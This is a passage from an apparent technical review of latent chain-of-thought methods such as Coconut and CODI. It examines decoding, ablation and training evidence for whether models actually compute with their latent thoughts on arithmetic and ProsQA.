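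A valid solution can be present without determining the output, as one of Coconut's wrong answers shows. Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the task is to find how much she had at first. The right answer is 100 − 40 = 60, but Coconut answers 140. Its thoughts contain the 40, and 60 is among the top ten tokens at the answer position, so the search finds the valid solution, but 140 ranks higher. The model apparently worked out the total allowance correctly and then added it instead of subtracting it. A guess from surface cues is unlikely to produce 140, so the mistake suggests that the model calculated in steps.

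### Longer solutions and missed ones

The search succeeds less often as solutions get longer. These figures are for correct answers on GPT-2, with question numbers allowed:

| Steps in the solution | Coconut, found (problems) | CODI, found (problems) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% (10) | 69% (13) |
| 2 | 99% (187) | 85% (222) |
| 3 | 95% (143) | 73% (172) |
| 4 | 79% (47) | 50% (88) |
| 5 | 38% (13) | 20% (20) |

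Some decline is inevitable because longer solutions have more numbers to find. But if the search found each step independently at the rate implied by the two-step problems, it would succeed on about 98% of Coconut's five-step problems and 67% of CODI's. The actual rates are far lower, at five of 13 and four of 20, though these samples are small. Coconut's decline starts where its arithmetic curriculum stops adding latent thoughts, after three written steps.

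Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite a related result by Liang and Pan, who studied CODI on a task with only one valid sequence of steps. The model encoded the intermediate states in problems with fewer than three steps but left out the middle states in longer ones. It computed the last step at the answer position, after its latent thoughts had ended.

The search can fail even when the model reasoned its way to the answer. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The written solution adds Monic's 36 to Bo's 40 to get 76, then adds Rani's 46. Coconut's thoughts contain 36, 46 and the total, 122, but not 76. The model probably added all three numbers in one step, which is valid but not among the known solutions. In another problem, the model seems to store 30% as 30, whereas the written solution uses 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their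 figures as a lower bound on how much one can decode. That is fair for these failures, but the lenient rule may inflate the number of successes.

### Do the numbers change with the question?

A second method by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, forward chaining, doesn't need a known solution and guards better against coincidence. It takes the highest-ranked integer in each thought as the result of a step, then lists the ways to produce that integer from the question's numbers, earlier results and integers in a preceding thought. To check a candidate step, the method changes one of the step's inputs and reruns the model. For example, if Carmen solved 6 crosswords instead of 3, the thought that held 30 should now hold 60.

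Each step gets three such checks. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method finds a complete solution for 93% of correct answers if each step must pass at least one check, 84% if it must pass at least two, and 67% if it must pass all three. The 460 test problems were selected to have distinct numbers that each fit in one token.

The strictest figure is the most convincing, as one worked example shows. Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and one thought holds 17. The method tests both 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10, where the 10 comes from an unrelated part of the question. The correct formula passes all three checks, while the irrelevant one passes only one. Changing the 22 changes both results by the same amount, so a single success can't distinguish the formulas.

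These checks show that the number in a thought depends on the numbers in the question as a calculation requires, but not that the answer depends on the number in the thought. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say explicitly that they don't claim such a dependence for either method. In their results for Coconut on Llama, the backtracking search with question numbers allowed finds a valid solution for at least 65% of the model's correct answers, yet the model loses little accuracy when average vectors replace its thoughts. Many of these solutions must therefore be readable in thoughts that the model doesn't need for its answers.

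The tests with average vectors and causal tracing showed a much stronger link from thoughts to answers on GPT-2. For CODI on Llama, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Cywiński and colleagues found the first two intermediate results of three-step problems stored in the third and fifth thoughts, and used activation patching to confirm that the model's performance depends on them. For these models, stepwise calculation in latent thoughts is the most natural explanation of the arithmetic results, at least for short problems.

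### The breadth-first search on ProsQA

Hao and colleagues used decoding to support a more ambitious claim, that Coconut performs a breadth-first search in its latent thoughts when it solves ProsQA problems. Such a search examines every category one link from the start, then every category two links away, and so on. They proposed that one vector represents several categories at once and that later thoughts drop the unpromising ones.

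Their probe interrupts the model after $k$ latent thoughts and makes it continue in words, starting with "Every". The probability of a category is then the product of the probabilities of the tokens in its name:

$$p(\text{category}) = \prod_i p\big(\text{tok}_i \mid \text{context}, \text{"Every"}, \text{tok}_{<i}\big).$$

The problem about Tom asks whether he is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and only terpus leads to the answer. After one thought, the probe compares the probabilities of "terpus" and "dumpus". After two thoughts, it compares the categories one link further on. Hao and colleagues found that the probability was at first spread over several categories and then concentrated on those that lead to the target. They interpreted the spread as parallel exploration and the concentration as progress in the search.

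Dilgren and Wiegreffe point out that even the first thought puts most of its probability on a single category, which they take to be the model's final answer. That reading doesn't fit the probe as described, because the probe compares categories one or two links away and a ProsQA answer is at least three links away. A more direct measurement still supports their general point.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the logit lens directly to the model's latent thoughts, without having it generate text. At each step, they measured how much probability went to the correct next category, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and all other names in the problem. With written reasoning, GPT-2 favoured the correct next category until the last step, when it favoured the final answer. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the first step on, with no visible progression. The example problems took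 five steps, so a model searching link by link could not have reached the answer so early. The same behaviour appeared on ProntoQA, but small models trained from scratch show a different pattern.

These probabilities are calculated only among the names in the problem. In sample readouts from *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Coconut's highest-ranked token on ProsQA is the answer marker at every position, so the names may share only a small part of the total probability. An early answer is still consistent with the removal tests, but it shows only when the answer becomes available, not how the model found it.

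Results on arithmetic offer little support for a parallel search either. Cui and colleagues ran rollouts of Coconut-style models from successive latent depths on GSM8K and found that the range of candidates shrinks with depth. A breadth-first search would normally widen until it started ruling out branches, so the shrinking range suggests that the model gradually commits to one solution. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* likewise found that arithmetic thoughts seldom decode to more than one intermediate result at once.

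### The same patterns without feedback

A pattern in latent thoughts is evidence for a mechanism only if models without that mechanism don't show the pattern. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore repeated both kinds of decoding on control models, including pause-as-thought, which is trained with Coconut's curriculum but has no feedback.

On ProsQA, Coconut reproduced the reported pattern, in which the probability of the correct category rises and the spread narrows as the number of thoughts grows. Pause-as-thought showed the same pattern, and on Llama arguably more clearly than Coconut did. On GPT-2, a Coconut model with a perturbed curriculum still had feedback but showed the reverse, with probabilities that started high and declined with depth. CODI, which has no curriculum, showed only a weak version of the pattern. The pattern thus follows the curriculum more closely than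 the feedback.

The probe measures a skill that the training loss rewards directly, which may explain this result. Once a latent thought has replaced "Tom is a terpus", the next sentence in the training text is "Every terpus is a brimpus". A model that has gone through the curriculum has therefore practised putting "terpus" after "Every" at this point, whether a latent thought or a pause token fills the gap. This skill doesn't guarantee that the final answer relies on the chain, since Coconut usually kept its old answer when Jin and colleagues redirected a link.

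In the arithmetic comparison, positions in Pause-as-thought decoded to intermediate results from the written solution more often overall than positions in CODI, although CODI is about 15 points more accurate. The study also tested whether thoughts match solution steps in order, the first thought with the first step and the second with the second. This match became much weaker with depth in every model, which contradicts the idea of a scratchpad filled in strict order. CODI's thoughts on GPT-2 tend to alternate between results and other tokens, which earlier work interpreted as alternating between calculating and storing. But similar alternation appeared in Coconut and even in the written-reasoning model, which had no latent training, and it disappeared from CODI on Llama.

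This is a strong objection to inferring feedback from decodable numbers. A pause-token model can compute 10 × 3 and 5 × 8 inside its layers, and the logit lens can decode both products. But CODI is an imperfect comparison because it differs from pause-as-thought in training as well as feedback. The count also includes single intermediate results, whereas Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search requires a complete solution in a workable order. Running that search on both pause-as-thought and Coconut would show whether feedback makes complete solutions easier to find.

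In the removal tests on GPT-2, Coconut depends far more on its latent thoughts for arithmetic than pause-as-thought does on its pause tokens. Decoding does not reveal this difference. Readable numbers can therefore appear in positions that matter little as well as those that matter a great deal.

### What decodable steps can rule out

A defender of latent reasoning could reply that intermediate results are evidence against guessing, whichever mechanism produces them. If a pause-token model represents 30 and 40 before it answers 70, it has done Carmen's multiplications, even if it did them in one pass. On this view, the control experiments show that the calculation happens in the layers rather than in the feedback loop, but they don't show that it is a shortcut.

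This reply is largely right for arithmetic. It is hard to see how a model that matched story patterns to likely answers would produce an intermediate result of 17 that changes correctly when either the 22 or the 5 changes. The forward-chaining results are especially hard to reconcile with guessing, and they don't depend on who is right about feedback. But they apply directly only to Coconut and CODI, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't test pause-token models.

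The reply doesn't apply to ProsQA, where the logit lens shows the final answer early but no sequence of steps leading to it. Decoding therefore gives no reason to think the model computes the answer soundly rather than relying on a cue.

Even on arithmetic, a model can calculate correctly and still choose its calculations by a shortcut. In the problem about promotions and bonuses among 600 employees, the dataset's solution computes 180, 60 and 240 before reaching 360. A model that always subtracts both groups would produce all these numbers, and the backtracking search would find a complete valid solution. Forward chaining wouldn't reveal the shortcut either, because it changes the numbers but not the relation between the groups. If the bonus share rose from 10% to 20%, the 60 would become 120 and the 240 would become 300, as the method predicts.

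Decoding could reveal the habit in the version where everyone with a bonus had also been promoted. A model following the habit would still compute the 240, even though accounting for the overlap makes it unnecessary.

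## Training conditions that make a model depend on its latent thoughts

Coconut depends on its latent thoughts for arithmetic but hardly uses them for ProsQA, although it has the same loop and a very similar curriculum for both. Whether a model uses its thoughts must therefore depend on the task, the data and the details of training. Several groups have tried to find out which of these matter, and two have changed Coconut's training on ProsQA to make it rely on its thoughts, or at least on the chain of statements in the question.

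### Why a model might bypass its latent thoughts

One proposed cause of shortcuts is a training loss that scores only the final answer. The loss is then the same whether the model reaches the right answer directly from the question or through six latent thoughts, and the direct route may be easier to learn.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested part of this explanation. They trained GPT-2 on GSM8K-Aug with latent thoughts and a loss on the answer alone, and neither of their two versions beat a model that answers immediately. They also measured how much training signal reaches each thought. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $z_t$ the latent thought at step $t$, the measure is the size of the gradient,

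$$\mathcal{G}(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_t} \right\rVert_2 .$$

The gradient was large at the first thought and small at the other five. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies on its early thoughts and does not use the later ones. That is plausible, but the model computes every later thought from the first, so the gradient at the first thought also includes its effects through the others. Some imbalance would therefore appear even in a model that used all six.

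A second possible cause is that the data give the model no reason to use its latent thoughts. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. In its first experiments, the latent tokens represented a region of an image that the model could already see in full, and training with them made the task hardly easier than training without them. The study then changed the data so that the model could get the visual information it needed only from the latent tokens. Interfering with the tokens now clearly hurt performance, which it had not done before. The study supplied these tokens from the correct intermediate image, so it didn't test whether a model would learn to produce useful ones. ProsQA resembles the first experiments, because the question already states the whole graph.

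The third explanation, still a conjecture, is that pretraining makes it easy for a model to learn to solve the task in one pass once the curriculum has supplied the steps. GPT-2 can't solve ProsQA in one pass without that help, since it reaches only about 76% when it trains on answers alone.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues have direct evidence for a more limited effect of pretraining. They gave Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model, inputs that averaged the embeddings of several random words. The model's predictions narrowed sharply in the last layers. This narrowing was absent in a copy with random weights, and it grew gradually across Pythia-1B's pretraining checkpoints. Pretraining thus seems to teach a network to settle on one word in its last layers, which is where Coconut takes its latent thoughts from. This may explain why a thought holds one candidate instead of several, but not why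 the answer wouldn't depend on the thought, since a thought that holds one candidate could still be a step in a chain of reasoning.

### Small models trained from scratch

To see what happens without pretraining, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2-style networks from random weights on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. The two-layer model scored 94.5% with its latent thoughts and 13.8% without them. In the fine-tuned models they tested, removing the latent thoughts lowered the score by at most one point.

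The two models' thoughts also differed. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer dominated from the first thought. In the two-layer model, the correct next category was the most probable at the intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours still had substantial probability. The pattern persisted even when the network first learned to solve the task with written steps.

*Reasoning by Superposition*, from which this setup comes, measured something similar with inner products, which are larger when a thought points in the same direction as a category's embedding. These are the averages for one of its three runs:

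| Categories | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not reachable | −0.37 | −0.26 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.59 | 1.55 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| At the frontier of the search | 5.09 | 2.69 | 2.11 | 2.27 |
| On the best path | 6.41 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 9.48 |

In *Reasoning by Superposition*, the first thought favours the best path only slightly over the rest of the frontier, while the fourth favours it by a factor of about four. The values were nearly the same in all three runs. This pattern is much closer to the search that Hao and colleagues described than anything researchers have found in fine-tuned models.

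*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why training could produce such mixtures without being designed to. It tracks, in a simplified model, the scores that determine how strongly a thought attends to each link. If these scores grew without limit, small differences between links could become all-or-nothing choices. The scores stay bounded under Coconut's loss, given a condition on the graph, but keep growing under a loss that explicitly rewards breadth-first search. The result assumes idealised training from a symmetric starting point, so it applies more naturally to small networks trained from scratch than to GPT-2.

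The 13.8% score is far below the 50% or so that guessing between the two options would give, probably because of how the models were trained. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained them to name the first category on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. A model that has learned this rule should name an early category when it has no thoughts, even if it could have worked out the final answer. The drop therefore shows that the output depends on the thoughts, but the model might use them partly to count how far along the path its answer should be.

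### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the width, the length of each hidden vector, at 768. They report one set of results in their main text and another, averaged over three random seeds, in an appendix. Accuracies are in percent, with and without latent thoughts:

| Layers | Main results, with / without | Three seeds, with / without |
|---|---|---|
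| 2 | 94.5 / 13.8 | 96.0 ± 0.9 / 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.2 / 16.0 | 96.9 ± 1.2 / 33.2 ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 95.2 / 53.0 | 83.4 ± 2.5 / 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 71.7 ± 8.8 / 54.4 ± 23.4 |

The three-seed results suggest that greater depth leads a model to bypass its thoughts, although the paper concludes from its main results that it doesn't. The average drop without thoughts is about 65 points for two and four layers but only 15 to 17 points for eight and twelve, though one of the four-layer runs kept 61.8%. In the deeper models, the final answer also appeared early, with no sign of intermediate steps, much as in the fine-tuned GPT-2. The paper states in its appendix that deeper models can extract the answer without latent tokens.

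In another experiment, they held the total number of parameters at about 15 million, so that deeper models had to be narrower:

| Layers | Width | With latent thoughts | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8 ± 4.9 | 39.7 ± 20.8 |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6 ± 4.3 | 73.2 ± 1.4 |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4 ± 7.1 | 70.0 ± 6.3 |

The twelve-layer model gains almost nothing from its thoughts and isn't very accurate. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues attribute the difference to width, which makes sense if a thought has to keep many categories apart in a single vector. Their other tests support a role for width. With two layers, accuracy rises from 67.1% at a width of 128 to 91.6% at 384, and no model with a width of 64 or less exceeds 68.3%, whatever its depth.

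A narrow network can't store a search in its thoughts, but width can't be the whole explanation, because the parameter-matched models also differ in depth. At the same width of 384, a four-layer model scored 90.5% with thoughts and 32.7% without, while the eight-layer model in the table scored 81.6% with them and 73.2% without. The extra layers apparently let the network do more in one pass, so it has less need to store a search in its thoughts. This is what one would expect if each layer can extend a search by about one link.

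### Why these models don't isolate pretraining

Pretraining may not be the reason GPT-2 bypasses its latent thoughts while networks without pretraining depend on theirs, because the two kinds of model differ in at least three other ways. The small networks read 40 symbols, whereas GPT-2 reads English sentences in which a name such as "gerpus" takes several tokens. The small networks were also trained to name one category after each number of thoughts, while the fine-tuned models followed the original curriculum and were trained to write out the rest of the solution. Finally, the clearest results come from networks with two or four layers, and GPT-2 has twelve.

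The twelve-layer network of width 768 removes the difference in depth, but its results vary too much to isolate the effect of pretraining. Without thoughts, it scored 54.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 23.4 points. Training GPT-2 from random weights on the original ProsQA text, with the original curriculum, would isolate that effect much better, but no published study appears to have done this.

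### A repair for Coconut on ProsQA

Cui and colleagues left the pretrained model alone and changed its training in two ways. The first change reuses data from earlier stages. At stage $k$, the share of examples in the format of an earlier or current stage $i$ is proportional to $i + 1$:

$$\Pr(i \mid k) = \frac{i+1}{\sum_{j=0}^{k}(j+1)}, \qquad 0 \le i \le k.$$

In ProsQA's final stage, $k$ is 6 and the weights add up to 28, so only a quarter of the examples use that stage's format and about 4% are fully written out. This mix keeps the model practising the written steps that it would otherwise forget.

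The second change applies in the early stages. The model normally trains on all the steps remaining after its latent thoughts and on the answer, but Cui and colleagues had it train only on the next step. In the Eva problem, a model with two latent thoughts would learn to continue with "Every jompus is a terpus" but would not yet learn to end with "gerpus". They hoped that training on the answer less often would make the model less likely to learn to map the question directly to the answer.

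They then tested four versions of GPT-2 with the same heavy noise as before. Accuracies are in percent:

| Training | Clean | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Coconut | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Reuse of earlier stages | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| Next step only | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Both | 93.6 | 4.4 |

Next-step training or reuse of earlier formats alone leaves the bypass almost intact, but together they make the model highly sensitive to its thoughts. Cui and colleagues don't test why both are necessary. One possibility is that next-step training removes the early reward for a direct answer, but later stages restore that reward unless the model keeps seeing earlier formats. With reuse alone, the model would keep practising the written steps, but each example would still include the answer.

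The repaired model clearly responds to its latent thoughts, but the 4.4% doesn't prove that it searches in them. A model that had only lost the relevant information would guess between the two options and be right about half the time. This one must usually do something other than guess, perhaps name a category from the middle of the chain. Scoring only the two options, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did with fine-tuned models, would show whether it had lost the answer or only stopped giving it. Changing a link in the graph would show whether the repair had also removed the model's reliance on cues.

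### Supervision and the diversity of candidates

Cui and colleagues propose that stronger supervision discourages shortcuts by tying each latent thought to a known step, but also leaves less room for a thought to represent several possible continuations.

To count candidates, they ran each GPT-2 model on arithmetic problems, let it complete its latent thoughts, and sampled 100 answers at random from its predicted probabilities. "Any correct" is the share of problems on which at least one of the 100 answers was right, and "majority correct" the share on which the most common answer was right:

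| Method | Supervision | Different answers, average | Any correct (%) | Majority correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut with data reuse | Weak | 15.84 | 69.1 | 39.4 |
| CODI | Weak | 12.96 | 70.4 | 42.2 |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 13.57 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| CoLaR | Strong | 3.21 | 23.3 | 18.4 |

The trade-off depends heavily on CoLaR's results. SIM-CoT, which has strong supervision, produces slightly more distinct answers than CODI, which has weak supervision. On Llama-3.2-1B, CoLaR averages 7.63 distinct answers, SIM-CoT 7.46 and CODI 6.39. Cui and colleagues suggest that CODI's count is low because stronger shortcuts cut its exploration short. With that addition, the theory can explain either a high or a low count for a weakly supervised method, so the counts do little to test it.

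The other half of the trade-off also has an exception, since SIM-CoT bypasses its thoughts on ProsQA despite its strong supervision.

A wide spread of answers isn't necessarily evidence of a search, because a model that is uncertain about the arithmetic will also produce many different numbers when sampled. Sampling more answers raised the chance that one was right, but the most common answer was no more accurate than the model's single best guess for CODI and CoLaR, and only slightly more accurate for SIM-CoT. If the thoughts hold several lines of reasoning, the models can't reliably select the right one.

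### When dependence appears and fades

All of these tests use fully trained models. Jin and colleagues instead tracked Coconut and CODI during training, using two kinds of measure. One is the model's responsiveness to a changed link. They multiply this by the model's accuracy on the original problems to report how often it gets both versions of a problem right.

The other measures concern the latent thoughts. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's normal answer, $\hat{y}^{*}$ its answer after the experimenters replace every latent thought, and $y$ the correct answer, then

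$$\mathrm{OCR} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}^{*} \neq \hat{y}\big], \qquad \mathrm{PWC} = \Pr\big[\hat{y}^{*} = y \mid \hat{y} = y\big].$$

The replacement thoughts were zeros, the average thought for each position, or random noise of the same length as the original thought. The output change rate (OCR) is the share of all answers that change after the replacement. The preserved-when-correct rate (PWC) is the share of originally right answers that stay right. If a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and replacing its thoughts changes ten answers, six of which had been right, the OCR is 10% and the PWC is 74 out of 80, or 92.5%.

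On ProsQA, noise changed 13.9% of Coconut's answers at epoch 6, when the model had one latent thought. The rate fell to 6.5% at epoch 15, 3.8% at epoch 20 and zero at epoch 48. It declined similarly in two more runs through epoch 25. Coconut on GPT-2 thus never depended much on its latent thoughts in this task.

At epoch 15, Coconut still followed most changes to the chain, but noise in its thoughts changed only about one answer in fifteen. Its ability to follow the chain must have depended mainly on the written steps and the question, and much of that ability disappeared when the curriculum removed more of those steps. Of 405 problem pairs, the number on which Coconut got both versions right fell from 220 to 128 between epochs 15 and 16, and the number on which it kept its old answer rose from 41 to 157.

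A model can also respond to a change in an individual problem without depending much on its latent thoughts. Jin and colleagues selected 41 pairs of original and edited problems for which Coconut solved both versions at both epoch 15 and epoch 48. They measured how much adding noise to the thoughts reduced the difference in log probability between the model's chosen option and the other option. On the edited problems, the median reduction was 1.93 at epoch 15 but only 0.13 at epoch 48. On these pairs, the finished model still followed the changed link but barely relied on its thoughts. It may have computed the answer soundly in a single pass, or it may have used a cue that happened to favour the new answer.

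Arithmetic shows a different pattern. Jin and colleagues trained one Coconut model on ordinary GSM8K-Aug problems and another on the same problems with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. They also replaced each problem's thoughts with those from another problem, the fairer version of the swapping test that Zhang and colleagues had run on exam questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed at epochs 4 and 25:

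| Task | Noise, epoch 4 / 25 | Thoughts from another problem, epoch 4 / 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended arithmetic | 64.1 / 87.4 | 88.7 / 93.2 |
| Two-option arithmetic | 31.6 / 10.1 | 33.3 / 11.3 |

An open-ended answer can change to any number, so it will change more often than a choice between two options. This affects how often each model's answers change, but it doesn't explain why one model came to rely more on its thoughts and the other less when both had the same kind of problem. A choice between two numbers may let a model reject an implausible one without finishing the calculation, which would remove the incentive to use the thoughts. The comparison can't establish this because the two models also started from different written-reasoning checkpoints.

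### Supervising the thoughts and replaying earlier stages

To test whether the curriculum causes the loss of responsiveness on ProsQA, Jin and colleagues kept Coconut at two latent thoughts for six extra epochs. Its responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69 during those epochs, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch with three thoughts. On three-step problems, which had no written steps left at that stage, it fell from 0.63 to 0.25. So the change of stage caused the drop, not longer training alone.

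Restarting the optimiser does not explain it on its own either. Coconut resets the optimiser at every epoch, yet its responsiveness hardly changed on average within a stage. Chen and colleagues found that these resets help on arithmetic, because old momentum otherwise suppresses the training signal for newly added thoughts.

Jin and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first gives each thought a target. Besides predicting the remaining text, the model must predict from thought $h_j$ the first token $c_j$ of the category that step $j$ reaches. If $T$ is the set of remaining text tokens and $m$ the number of replaced steps, the loss becomes

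$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|T| + m}\left[\sum_{t \in T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(c_j \mid h_j)\right].$$

For Eva, the second thought would have to predict the first token of "jompus". In a sample of training problems, 17% of these first tokens also began another category's name, so the target is sometimes ambiguous.

The second remedy, stage replay, resembles the data reuse of Cui and colleagues. Each example has a 0.3 probability of returning to an earlier stage in which at least one of its steps is still written out. The table shows runs that started from the last epoch in which every step was written out, then followed a shortened curriculum. "Partly written" means that the model received only two latent thoughts at test time and could write out later steps.

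| Training | Fully latent: accuracy (%) / responsiveness | Partly written: accuracy (%) / responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 / 0.10 | 89.5 / 0.10 |
| Supervised thoughts | 95.6 / 0.30 | 84.6 / 0.27 |
| Stage replay | 91.7 / 0.09 | 83.6 / 0.53 |
| Both | 95.8 / 0.28 | 88.0 / 0.56 |

Supervising the thoughts nearly triples responsiveness in fully latent mode, to about 0.3. This is still well below the 0.5 that guessing would give, so most of the model's answers still follow whatever cue it had learned. Written reasoning gets both versions right on 55% of pairs, compared with 28% for the best fully latent run.

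Replay doesn't improve fully latent reasoning, but it preserves the model's ability to reason in writing after a few latent thoughts. This agrees with the finding that data reuse alone didn't remove the bypass. The standard model scores the same with two thoughts as with six, probably because it skips the written steps and answers immediately.

Jin and colleagues report no replacement tests for these modified models. The supervised model follows the graph more often, but it may do so in its layers while it reads the question, with the targets serving as extra training in following links. Training a pause-token model with the same targets would help show whether the improvement depends on the latent thoughts. The runs also cover only GPT-2 on ProsQA.

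### Does dependence make a model better?

On ProsQA, making models depend more on their latent thoughts has not made them more accurate. The repair by Cui and colleagues lowers accuracy from 97.8% to 93.6%, or 21 fewer correct answers out of 500. The drop seems to come from next-step training, since that change alone gives the same 93.6%. Supervised thoughts raise accuracy by six points over the standard run of the shortened curriculum, but not above the 96.5% that Coconut reached with the full curriculum on the same 405 problems.

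On arithmetic, greater dependence on latent thoughts did not come with higher accuracy. On problems with two answer options, Coconut scored 86.8%, against 82.8% for written reasoning, while its dependence on its thoughts was fading. On open-ended problems, it depended on them heavily and scored 35.6%, against 44.6% for written reasoning. CoLaR, the method most sensitive to losing its thoughts, is also the least accurate of the four on arithmetic.

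In other cases accuracy and dependence rise together. Among the small networks trained from scratch, those that depend most on their thoughts also score highest, presumably because they have too few layers to solve the task in one pass. Reusing earlier stages raised Coconut's arithmetic accuracy on GPT-2 from 34.1% to 41.1%, and from 24.9% to 33.5% when the training solutions were in ordinary sentences. Cui and colleagues attribute this to better intermediate thoughts, although they didn't compare how much the old and new models depended on them. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy is higher when a decoder can recover more information about the written steps from the thoughts. However, this is a correlation across training methods, and a decoder can recover information that the model doesn't use.

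The best argument for dependence is that in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, the bottleneck model, which must answer from its latent thoughts alone, handled chains longer than any in training better than the other models did. The study also compared each model's internal states with the successive stages of a forward search. The bottleneck model's states followed the order of those stages most consistently, and the model that could also look back at the question came second. The states of the direct and pause-token models showed almost no such order.

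The bottleneck model was only slightly more accurate on long chains than the model that could look back, so forcing a model to depend on its latent thoughts added little once it had the feedback loop. Both were small networks trained from scratch. Neither the repaired Coconut nor the one with supervised thoughts has been tested on longer chains.
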